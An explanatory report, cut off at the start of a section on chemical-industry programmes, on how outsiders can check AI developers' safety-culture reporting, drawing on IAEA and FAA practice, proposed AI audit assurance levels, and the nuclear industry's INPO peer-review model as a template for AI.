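# Safety-culture reporting by AI developers: how it can be checked, and where voluntary peer review falls short

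## What safety culture is, and how a report on it can be checked

Safety culture is the set of shared attitudes and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in an organisation's daily choices. Nuclear safety experts named the idea in the 1980s, aviation took it up, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face questions about theirs. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve AI companies had published a safety framework by May 2025, meaning a policy on which AI risks the company tests for and what it will do about them. A report on safety culture covers whether people inside the company keep the promises in its framework, who answers for safety, whether staff can raise concerns, and what the company will fix and by when. Readers outside the company need some way to check such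 a report, because a company with a weak safety culture and a good communications team can publish much the same text as a company with a strong safety culture.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 in *Frontier AI Auditing* and found that outside assessors focused mostly on what AI models can do and are inclined to do, with comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk or to their safety culture.

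### The term and where it comes from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the United Nations' International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 summary report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. The panel blamed the accident mainly on the operators' actions, but in 1992 it shifted the main blame to the reactor's design. In both reports, it considered poor safety culture, among managers as well as operators, a major underlying factor.

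The panel defined safety culture in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which makes safety an overriding priority, so that nuclear plant safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". The wording has hardly changed since. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), an entry in a radiation-protection glossary, reproduces the IAEA's 2016 version, which differs mainly in covering "protection and safety" in general rather than nuclear plant safety.

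An organization shows how highly it ranks safety only when safety competes with another goal. One of the panel's examples is a plant that stays shut over a safety question while staff worry about the delay. What managers tell staff then is evidence of their real priorities. An AI developer faces a similar situation when a test result threatens a release date.

The panel also expected organisations to respond to any description of good practice with "But this is what we do already". It answered that attitudes are intangible but produce tangible signs, which an assessor can test. It supplied a long appendix of questions for this purpose, such as whether staff can cite examples that illustrate what the safety policy means, and whether anyone can name a case in which a person's attitude to safety decided a promotion. The panel wanted organisations to use the questions to examine themselves and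 warned against treating them as a yes/no checklist.

### Why neither the policy nor the accident record settles it

Edgar Schein, an organisational theorist, divided culture into three levels. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a study chapter on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses this division as its starting point. The surface level consists of artifacts, such as how people get rewarded or punished. The middle level is the values that an organisation professes in mission statements and written policies. The deepest level is shared assumptions, which members take so much for granted that they can't readily put them into words. A safety policy belongs to the middle level because it records what the leadership professes, and staff may assume something quite different about what gets people promoted.

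More documentation doesn't close that gap. The 1991 panel said that sound procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically, and the IAEA conceded soon afterwards that even comprehensive checks on equipment, documents and procedures would not necessarily reveal how strong a safety culture is. A later IAEA leaflet described visible behaviour as the superficial level of culture, from which an investigator has to infer the underlying assumptions.

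Over a long enough period, the accident record is harder evidence. The IAEA panel accepted that a plant's safety performance reflects its culture "in the long term". But serious accidents are rare, so a careless operator can have a clean record for years. Counts of small incidents can also mislead, because a workforce that reports every slip produces a worse-looking log than one that hides them. The panel warned managers against sanctions that encourage people to conceal errors. Long-term evidence may never be available for AI, because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues point out that these changes can make an audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

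### The reporting cycle, and what an outsider can test in it

There is no accepted standard for reporting on safety culture at AI companies, but nuclear and aviation practice supplies the parts of one. Together they form a cycle in which a company appoints an institutional lead, examines itself, writes up the result, has someone review it, promises improvements and then shows whether it made them, leaving separate evidence at each step.

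The institutional lead is the named person who answers for the report and the promises in it. Naming someone proves little without evidence of that person's rank and support. The IAEA panel asks whether a senior manager has safety as a prime responsibility, what support that manager gets, and how the manager's standing compares with that of the heads of other functions. An outsider can ask for the organisation chart, the budget, the board agendas, and an example of a decision that changed because the lead objected. The National Academies recommended that the manager of the FAA's safety culture assessment report regularly to both the head of its aviation safety office and the FAA Administrator. They added that senior managers can't delegate the work of strengthening the culture to whoever runs the survey.

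In a self-assessment, an organisation examines its own practices. The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities*, guidance for a related field, combines surveys, interviews, document review and direct observation. A checker should ask to see the questionnaire, because a statement that staff were surveyed does not show what the survey measured. In 2022 the FAA's safety office gave its staff a general survey of organisational culture that did not directly measure safety traits, and some respondents could not see how the questions related to their work. For 2023 the office switched to questions based on ten traits of safety culture that the IAEA had published.

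The submission is the written report of the self-assessment, which the company hands to a reviewer or publishes. An outsider checks it by picking a sentence, asking which record or interview it rests on, and examining that source. If there is both a full and a public version, a reviewer with access to both can see which findings the public version omits.

The review may be a peer review, by experts from other organisations in the same industry, or a third-party review, by a body that is neither the assessed organisation nor one of its competitors. Readers can judge the review by looking at who chose the reviewer, what the reviewer asked to see, and what the company refused. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list and explain any exclusions, including denied access, and want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They would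 let the company correct factual errors in a draft, and would put its objections on the record so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

Then the organisation draws up an action plan, a list of promised improvements, each with an owner, a date and a measure of completion. The National Academies advised the FAA to choose two or three major goals and a short list of actions, and to evaluate those actions in the next assessment. A good item is specific enough that one can picture the evidence that it failed, which rules out "Strengthen our speak-up culture". An item such as "By 31 March the head of security will have answered every concern that is more than 30 days old" would fail if any of those concerns were still unanswered on that date.

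Assessment cycles tend to stall at follow-up, as the FAA's case illustrates. In December 2020, Congress required annual assessments. By March 2024 the safety office had completed its second survey but not the second assessment, and senior managers were still reviewing plans for reporting back to the people who had answered the survey. The National Academies' committee said it lacked evidence that the highest managers were learning from the results and acting on them. An outsider with little access can detect stalled follow-up by comparing two successive action plans and looking for items that disappeared or were given a later date. Someone with more access can put the IAEA panel's question to managers by asking them to name changes that resulted from a review.

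### One claim, from slogan to register

Take the claim "staff can raise concerns". As a slogan on a careers page it gives a checker nothing to work with.

A written policy is better because it names the person who receives concerns, forbids retaliation and perhaps sets a deadline for a reply. Among the IAEA's ten traits of safety culture, as the National Academies list them, one includes staff feeling free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation, and another includes staff hearing what the organisation did about those concerns. An outsider can compare a policy with those two requirements, but the text doesn't show whether any employee has ever used it.

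A register of concerns lets a reviewer check parts of a company's report on its safety culture. For each concern, the register records the date it was received, its subject, the person responsible, the decision, the date it was closed and the date of the reply to whoever raised it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a company reports that it received 40 concerns in a year, that it closed 34 of them, half of those within three weeks, and that two have been open for more than six months. The reviewer can compare each figure with the entries in the register and see whether it is wrong.

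A company's record of closed concerns may well be wrong, because "closed" can mean that someone fixed the problem or only that someone ticked a box. So the reviewer, not the company, picks entries to check and asks for the correspondence behind each. If staff falsely marked 4 of 40 concerns as closed, a random sample of 10 has about a 30 per cent chance of missing all four, and a sample of 20 about 5 per cent. With only 40 entries the reviewer might as well read them all, but a large company could have thousands.

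Sampling the register can't uncover a concern that nobody entered, so the reviewer has to ask staff in private what they have raised and then look for it in the register. The conversations need to be private because people censor themselves. Homewood and colleagues attribute this to fear of retaliation, a belief that speaking up changes nothing, high pay that employees want to keep, and uncertainty over what their confidentiality agreements allow. They also cite research in which people acted dishonestly as a group when the group shared the reward, and note that a model's release or a rise in the company's market value could be such a reward. Their remedies include interviews that staff can believe are anonymous, protection for whistleblowers, and a clear statement from management of what staff may tell a reviewer. They also cite encouraging evidence that employees may tell outside reviewers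 about problems they had kept from senior management.

An empty register is still hard to interpret. The company may have no problems, or nobody there may trust the channel, and the interviews are the only way to tell which.

### What a survey percentage can bear

A company may back the same claim with a survey. Suppose it has 1,000 staff, 60 per cent of them reply, and 90 per cent of those who reply agree that they can raise concerns safely. The company knows that 540 people agree, 60 don't, and 400 didn't answer, so it would be wrong to report that "90 per cent of staff agree". The true share is 54 per cent if all 400 non-respondents disagree, 74 per cent if they split evenly, and 94 per cent if they all agree.

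If a share *r* of staff reply and a share *p* of the replies are favourable, the share of all staff who would answer favourably lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The width of this range is the share of staff who did not reply, regardless of how the others answered.

The National Academies report response rates of 30 per cent for the FAA safety office's 2022 survey and 37 per cent for its 2023 survey, compared with about 40 per cent in most surveys of federal employees and 70 per cent or more at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If 90 per cent of respondents gave a particular answer, as in the invented example, the share of all staff who would give it could be anywhere from 27 to 97 per cent at a 30 per cent response rate, and from 63 to 93 per cent at a 70 per cent rate.

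The extremes are unlikely, and a company can make them less likely still. For 2023 the FAA's office had a neutral outside party run the survey to protect anonymity, and gave each person 20 questions out of more than 80, so that the average reply took under eight minutes. Its respondents matched the workforce in their mix of frontline and management posts. That is more reassuring for a question about training, say, than for one about fear, because the people most afraid to speak may also be the most likely to ignore the survey, at every grade.

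Averages also don't show where the problems are. The 60 people who disagreed in the example could be scattered across the company, or they could all work in the team that tests models before release. A reader should therefore look for the number of staff invited, the number who replied, the exact question and a breakdown by department, with small groups merged so that individuals can't be identified. Still, the National Academies call the numbers "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change" and value a survey mainly for the conversations it starts.

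### How much confidence an audit can support

A reader who learns that a company was audited still needs to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), grades of confidence that depend on how much an auditor sees and how little they take on trust. They also estimate the levels' costs, with what they call very high uncertainty.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What can still escape | Rough cost |
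|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of one AI system from outside; organisation chart, signed statements, talks with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Trouble in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
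| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; any process or decision, all relevant staff, continuing sight of internal safety communications | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and hardware checks; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

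For assessing safety culture, the important difference is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect gaps between documentation and practice, which are most of what a safety culture assessment is meant to find. At AAL-2, the auditor reads escalation logs and decision records and asks staff in several departments how decisions get made in practice. The sampled register and the private interviews belong at this level. An AAL-3 audit adds a safety culture assessment across departments and lets the auditor see major decisions as managers make them. This is close to having an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company.

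Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable AI, and want the few leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments soon. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models and would be candidates to carry out such audits, so a reader may want to discount their enthusiasm for audits a little. The scheme is still useful, because an auditor who states a level has to acknowledge what the audit could not have found.

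They also insist that the auditor look at the whole company. An auditor who examines only part of it can make what they call an abstraction error, drawing conclusions that are right about that part but wrong about the company. A developer's best-known product may be well controlled while a riskier model runs internally with wider permissions. Engineers may loosen a filter after the audit, or combine safe components into an unsafe system. The public service may be secure while the file containing the model itself, which a thief would want, is less well protected. Knowledge of the organisation helps with all of these, since an auditor who knows who wrote a document, and under what incentives, can judge how far to believe it. If staff mention corner-cutting in interviews, the auditor may also discover a missing technical safeguard that could not have been found by testing a single model.

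There is less agreement on how often to assess safety culture. Brundage and colleagues base the frequency on how fast things change. They propose automated monitoring of a system's behaviour, a fresh review after a release or a serious incident, and a periodic in-depth assessment, for example annual or semiannual, of slow-moving things such as governance and safety culture. The National Academies found even an annual survey too frequent to pick up shifts in a large organisation's culture, and noted that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission surveys its staff every three to five years. But they still wanted the FAA to assess its culture every year, using focus groups and feedback to staff in the years without a survey, which is close to what Brundage and colleagues propose.

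### The choices in a third-party compliance review

A third-party compliance review, in which an outside body checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, is narrower and already feasible. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning one. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would keep the risks down if everyone followed it. A company can therefore pass a compliance review because it promised very little or made only vague promises. For example, no conduct could breach a clause they quote from Anthropic's framework of the time, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions.

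No single type of reviewer has all the skills needed. Homewood and colleagues rate the four big accounting firms highly on risk management, compliance work, reputation and handling confidential information, but low on knowledge of AI. Specialist AI evaluators know the systems but had never done a compliance review. Law firms are experienced at interviewing staff, and legal privilege can keep their findings confidential, which benefits the company more than the public. Consultancies, AI audit firms and security auditors each have some of the needed skills. Homewood and colleagues lean towards pairing an accounting firm with an AI evaluator. Whichever type of reviewer is used, the company chooses it and normally pays it, an arrangement that has caused problems in other industries.

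What the reviewer reads matters more for safety culture than who the reviewer is. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible sources into four tiers:

- structural: organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements by management
- procedural: internal reports, process documents, approval emails
- operational: staff interviews, meetings the reviewer sits in on, walkthroughs of a task from start to finish
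- technical: test results, system logs, access to the models

Homewood and colleagues say that structural sources give no insight into safety culture or the experience of staff, and that procedural sources miss unwritten norms. A reviewer begins to see how people behave only with operational sources, which also take more of the company's staff time and expose more of its secrets. The worry about secrets has some basis, since Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020.

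The reviewer can grade each promise as written, which costs little but leaves vague promises vague. Alternatively, the company can first translate its promises into controls, which are specific measures that are either in place or not, and the reviewer can then test a random sample of them. For the earlier claim, the controls might be that two named people receive concerns, that each concern gets an answer within 14 days, and that the board sees the overdue ones every quarter. However, people can carry out every control mechanically, a weakness the IAEA's panel saw in 1991. A third method is to grade processes on a five-step maturity scale, from "reactive" to "optimized", usually with the middle step as the target. This shows the company more ways to improve, but it costs more, and auditors seldom use it for compliance.

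A company can disclose nothing, state only that a review took place, publish a summary report, or publish a detailed one with the follow-up actions. Staff and managers may talk more freely if the findings stay private, but the public then gets no assurance, and the company is under less pressure to fix what the reviewer found. In the most minimal package that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads structural documents when the company chooses, the company announces that a review happened, and no finding delays any release. Their comprehensive version draws on all four tiers every 12 months. The company publishes a summary, shares the details privately with key stakeholders, and holds back certain development or deployment steps until it complies in key areas.

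## Nuclear power: operators who inspect each other

US nuclear utilities have inspected each other's plants for more than forty years, and several people who want peer review among AI companies take them as the model. The practice began after part of the radioactive core melted in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict government rules, but it addressed its first recommendation to the industry, which it said must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". In December 1979, two months after the commission's report, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

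INPO is a non-profit company governed by its members. Chief executives of the utilities sit on its board, and the utilities' dues supply most of its budget of about $110 million a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, inspects plants for compliance with the law, while INPO grades them against a higher standard that it calls excellence. According to INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously.

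The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is INPO's global counterpart. The industry formed it after the Chernobyl accident to share good practice and lessons, as an INPO executive recalls in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO runs one of WANO's four regional centres. WANO also reviews new reactors before they start up, and its *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) guides operators through that review and a similar one by the IAEA.

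### One evaluation, from start to finish

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, and its *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) gives a detailed outside account of INPO's method. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO evaluated each site every two years.

The team had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, and a third were utility employees on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers who joined for that one inspection and could not come from the utility under review. The team spent two weeks reviewing data the plant had sent ahead, then two weeks on site.

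There they watched people work, talked to them, and put the control-room staff through exercises in the plant's simulator. When the timing allowed, they also observed a startup, a shutdown or a refuelling. They covered technical departments such as maintenance and chemistry, as well as matters that span departments, such as safety culture and how the plant corrects its own mistakes. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) explains that the team looks for evidence on safety culture from the first day of data analysis and raises the subject with the utility's chief executive at the end. INPO discourages box-ticking and does not write its reports as checklists.

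Writing the report took another week, and reviewing it with INPO's president took perhaps one more. The utility's chief executive then attended an exit meeting to hear the plant's strengths, areas for improvement and grade from 1 to 5. The team often also shared hunches about problems it could not yet document but thought might hurt performance later. A reviewer would be unlikely to include such hunches in a document meant for publication.

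The grade grew out of a 1983 workshop where INPO gave each chief executive a set of indicators for their stations, including its judgement of overall performance. A 1 means excellent. INPO defines a 5 as performance that leaves the margin to nuclear safety "substantially reduced", and the oil spill commission reports that a 5 triggers a shutdown. INPO last gave a 5 in the late 1980s. When the commission wrote, about 40 per cent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent (roughly seven to ten sites) had a 3 or 4.

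Once a year, usually in November, INPO's president met privately with the utility chief executives and told them every site's grade. Any executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, in front of all the conference guests, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1, which one former chief nuclear officer compared to winning an Academy Award. Peers, who had a stake in the result, asked what a weak utility was doing about its problems and sometimes offered to lend it people.

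The utility must also respond in writing, and INPO includes the response and the promised corrective actions in its final report. The next team checks whether those actions worked. If a utility ignores the findings, INPO's chief executive goes to the utility's chief executive, then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. INPO said in 2007 that it had never needed to suspend a member.

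INPO has since changed the cycle. WANO peer reviews, with teams of 18 to 25 people, now alternate with INPO visits, which take place at the two-year mark between reviews. INPO sends a base team of four and adjusts its size according to the plant's record. Between visits, INPO staff each monitor about six stations and send the station leaders an assessment twice a quarter. Strong plants therefore see fewer inspectors in person than they did in 2010, while INPO sees more of their data.

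### Private grades and insurance premiums

This reporting cycle is complete except that the public never sees the submission. It has a named executive who answers for the result, an action plan and a follow-up. INPO gives a plant's results to utility chief executives and site managers. When a finding could help other plants, INPO posts it on a members' website without the plant's name. Members agree not to pass reports outside the company or use them for commercial advantage, and they try to keep INPO documents out of lawsuits.

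INPO justifies its confidentiality by arguing that staff speak frankly to evaluators only if they trust that the information will stay private and be used for improvement. That is plausible, given how readily employees censor themselves in front of outside reviewers. But confidentiality also means that people who live near a plant cannot look up its grade.

The regulator, the NRC, learns more about INPO's findings than people living near the plants do. INPO meets the NRC four times a year to discuss trends, and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. If INPO discovers a breach that is reportable under federal rules, it tells the utility first and then makes sure the report reaches the NRC. INPO said in 2007 that the industry encouraged stations to let NRC staff read their INPO evaluations on site.

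INPO's private ratings affect what plant owners pay for insurance. Owners insure against losses on their own sites with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an industry mutual. NEIL's staff can read the ratings at INPO's office, and NEIL charges sites with top ratings lower premiums. It also requires owners to be active INPO members or to show that they have arranged equivalent oversight. Nobody had tried the second option when the oil spill commission wrote, and the commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss removing cover from any utility that left INPO. So membership is legally voluntary, but a utility that quit might be unable to insure its reactors.

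NEIL's premiums reflect the risk to the plant, though, which overlaps with the risk to the public but leaves much of it out. NEIL covers interrupted power, decontamination and damage to the owner's property, but it does not compensate neighbours. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also limits what operators owe for an accident.

### Did it make the plants safer?

In the early 1980s, by INPO's figures, a typical US plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum annual output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 per cent and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven. Serious events have also been rare. From 2007 to 2023, the NRC counted two events at commercial reactors that met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", the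 category it reports to Congress. They were a failed valve at Browns Ferry in 2010 and a fire at Fort Calhoun in 2011.

INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for that improvement. The NRC also responded to Three Mile Island by ordering plants to write procedures for coping with accidents, and utilities had their own reasons to keep reactors running. Recovering from an emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to Place, INPO's head of industry strategy. No comparable group of US plants stayed outside INPO, so its effect can't be isolated. The closest thing to an estimate in these accounts is a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect on the fleet and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that study and quotes warm praise from the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, who called INPO's process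 "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

Nieh is well placed to compare the two, but he has a reason to praise INPO, because he wants to cut the NRC's own inspections and defends the cuts by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. The oil spill commission, which had less at stake, wrote more cautiously that INPO "does appear to have helped". It noted that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had faulted INPO for inspecting some plants with too little rigour and scepticism, and had questioned whether a body the industry pays for can judge impartially.

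The strongest evidence of INPO's power over a single member comes from Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, responded poorly, so INPO sent more inspectors and more letters. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut. When the company submitted a plan for restarting, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Other utilities took note. But more than three years passed between the first findings and the executives' departures, and the order to shut came from the regulator.

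The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is the hardest case for INPO's defenders. In March 2002, when INPO was 22 years old, the plant found that leaks from cracked tubes had badly corroded the lid of its reactor vessel, a vital barrier against radiation release. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit for Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since Three Mile Island. A lessons-learned task force judged it preventable. According to the task force's findings in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the owner had not given safety issues proper attention, and the owner, the NRC and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up relevant experience from other plants. Two similar cases of corrosion had occurred in 1987.

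That finding is worse for INPO than a missed crack would be, because passing on experience from one plant to the next is one of INPO's main purposes. Peer pressure works on a utility that does worse than the others, but it does much less about a danger that all of them underrate, because the visiting engineers share the same assumptions.

The regulator also failed to catch what the peer reviewers had missed. CBS News' *Nuke Plant Risk Miscalculated?* reported the congressional auditors' view that government inspectors should have recognised the warning signs years earlier. The NRC had let Davis-Besse postpone its inspection by about six weeks. The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff allowed the delay largely out of concern for the owner's finances. ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant* reports that the agency's chairman attacked that conclusion. Two layers of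 oversight are worth having only if they tend to fail for different reasons, and here both missed the same evidence.

The industry learned quickly after the scare at Davis-Besse, as it had after the one in 1979. INPO calls the case a "defining moment". In 2002 it told every US station to work through the case with its managers and supervisors, to periodically assess its own respect for safety, and to investigate any abnormal reading that nobody could readily explain. INPO's evaluation teams then reviewed what each station had done, and in 2003 INPO began special visits to look for this kind of corrosion. After the task force made 51 recommendations, the NRC improved its inspections of parts prone to cracking.

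Fukushima raises similar doubts about WANO. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, was a WANO member in 2011, but membership did not lead it to protect its reactors against the tsunami that disabled them. WANO keeps its plant reviews confidential, so the public can't easily tell whether reviewers missed the weakness or raised it and got no response. The scope of review looks different now. INPO's 2007 list of six functional areas for plant evaluations did not include emergency preparedness, while its 2025 account of WANO reviews lists emergency preparedness and fire protection. In the United States, however, the main change after Fukushima was legally required. The NRC ordered every plant to prepare for events worse than its designers had planned for, checked the work on site and later wrote the requirement into its rules.

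### What held the scheme up

INPO depended on the belief that one utility's accident would hurt all of them. Joseph Rees, who wrote a 1994 book on INPO, called the utilities "hostages of each other". Fukushima later gave support to this belief when it helped to end hopes of a nuclear revival in the United States, where no reactor had failed, and spurred Germany to close its plants. But the belief took hold only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Officials whom Rees interviewed remembered that each utility had minded its own business before then. An industry that looks too divided for peer review today might seem less so after a serious accident of its own.

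Peer review was also easier because utilities had little to fear from each other's engineers. Many sold electricity in separate territories, and they used a small number of well-known reactor designs, so a visitor who learned how another plant maintained its pumps could not take away its customers. Competition has since grown. INPO acknowledged in 2007 and 2025 that its members compete in some places, but says they kept sharing safety information while withholding power-market data. Peer review can evidently survive some competition, at least when companies compete on the price of electricity rather than on reactor design.

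This condition is harder to meet in the oil industry. The head of ExxonMobil told the oil spill commission that "safety is not proprietary" in describing how his company shares its best practices. He thought the industry could look at INPO's principles, but stressed that oil companies keep moving to new places and new technologies. The official who then regulated offshore drilling warned that companies might not want inspections that revealed confidential technical information to one another. Executives also needed assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. The commission still recommended an industry safety institute, provided it was separate from the oil lobby and supplemented a government regulator.

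That proviso matters because a voluntary scheme can fail when nobody with legal powers backs it. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the fall in house prices. Nuclear operators never had that much freedom. INPO could embarrass Philadelphia Electric and help force out its managers, but only the NRC could order the company to shut down its reactors.

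INPO also matches industry salaries, which a public agency usually can't do. The commission said this was why INPO avoided the shortage of expertise that government inspectors often face.

### The newcomers of 2026

All of these supports are now under some strain. Dozens of companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. In April 2026 Camacho found that of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The pilot's target was to have reactors sustaining fission by 4 July.

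Some of the others were open to joining later. Oklo, backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, hoped to join the supplier programme as early as this year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was "too early" to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, thought newcomers tend to see INPO as red tape because they haven't yet benefited from fewer shutdowns.

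Many of these companies have only designs and no plant to inspect, so it would be unfair to call this a boycott. Eleven reactor vendors had joined the supplier programme, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies. INPO built its methods around large conventional reactors and is still working out how to apply them to small ones. In 2023 it adopted a separate strategy for bringing in new operators and suppliers. Insurers may also push newcomers towards INPO, since they consult its standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

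The NRC is planning fewer inspections at the White House's direction, and its chair defends this by citing a safety culture that INPO spent decades building among its existing members. If some newcomers stay outside INPO, they could get less oversight from both their peers and the regulator than any US operator has had since 1979. An accident at one of them would also damage the older utilities, which is why Place speaks of a risk to "the entire industry" if the newcomers don't join.

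### An INPO for AI

The idea of copying INPO has gained supporters. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and argue that industry bodies can use AI companies' expertise and resources to address emerging risks. They make five recommendations to industry consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, which the big AI developers formed, and two to national regulators.

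David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California San Diego, made the argument more bluntly in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. He sits on INPO's advisory board, so he knows the model well and presumably favors it. Victor says regulation has two jobs. The first is to learn about new risks and teach companies to avoid the worst of them, and the second is to impose rules and punish those who break them. INPO does the first, and he thinks AI executives who call for regulation mostly mean the first. He argues that reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than none, and that the industry has the people who know. Since a few companies control most of the frontier market, a consortium could start with the large ones working in the United States and expand from there. The idea is already circulating among the companies. In July, Demis Hassabis, who leads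 Google's AI work, sketched a self-regulatory body modeled on one part of finance.

Victor himself raises the main practical objection, that few AI companies will want to lend out key employees or risk losing intellectual property. At INPO, people on loan make up about a third of the technical staff, usually for 18 to 24 months. INPO also expected the industry to supply another 650 peers for short assignments in 2025, or about 30 for each of its 22 members. A similar arrangement would require an AI company to lend senior researchers for longer than many models stay current, and to admit its rivals' researchers in return.

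Even AI companies willing to host peer reviewers would have trouble protecting their secrets. Nuclear peer review works partly because visitors take home good ideas, such as better ways to maintain a reactor. A researcher visiting a rival AI company might learn why a training run went well, which the rival would pay a great deal to keep secret. Confidentiality agreements can stop visitors from passing on documents, but can't make them forget what they learned.

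Victor proposes hiring permanent inspectors instead of borrowing them from competing developers. He thinks enough top engineers worry about keeping AI under control to staff a permanent body, if it pays them well. That could work, and INPO already matches industry pay. It would also turn most of the peer review into third-party review, because the inspectors would no longer be colleagues on leave from a competitor. The plan would keep only INPO's funding model, its shared standards and perhaps its private meetings of chief executives.

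A review confined to safety culture would expose fewer secrets than a full technical review. A reviewer can read a register of staff concerns, or ask why managers overruled an objection to a release, without seeing how the company trained its model. Complaints about an unreleased model would still reveal some secrets, but the company could show those entries only to the review body's permanent staff and let peers from other developers read the rest.

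Incentives are a harder problem than staffing. In October 2026, Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* borrowed Rees's image and called the largest AI companies hostages of one another. He describes how one company's disaster could discredit the rest, as in nuclear power, but he also writes that if one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. Utilities gained no market share from lapses such as the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom, so they had no such reason to copy a careless neighbour. When recklessness gives a company a competitive advantage, the rivals who ought to apply peer pressure are under pressure to relax their own standards. If they all do so, peer review may not catch the problem, since reviewers failed to catch a shared habit before Davis-Besse.

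Victor doubts that any AI incident has been frightening enough to produce a serious scheme, and he thinks fierce competition would threaten any scheme that leaves some companies out. He also thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the government, under any president, seems to have lost its ability to intervene credibly. INPO's founders had a recent accident and a regulator that could close their plants, but an AI consortium founded now would have to persuade its members to accept bad grades from each other without a comparable accident or regulator.

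## Two tests from polluting industries: a voluntary code, and a change in who pays the auditor

INPO sent engineers from other utilities into its members' plants, and it had the backing of a regulator that could shut down reactors. In 1989, US chemical companies started a much lighter programme, Responsible Care, in which each company assessed itself and reported its progress to its trade association. The government separately required these companies to report each plant's toxic emissions, so researchers could check whether members cleaned up faster than companies outside the programme.

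Outside auditors are the obvious alternative to self-assessment, but they have a conflict of interest if the companies they audit choose and pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and the pollution regulator changed that arrangement for a randomly chosen half of a group of factories and kept it for the rest.

### What the chemical companies promised

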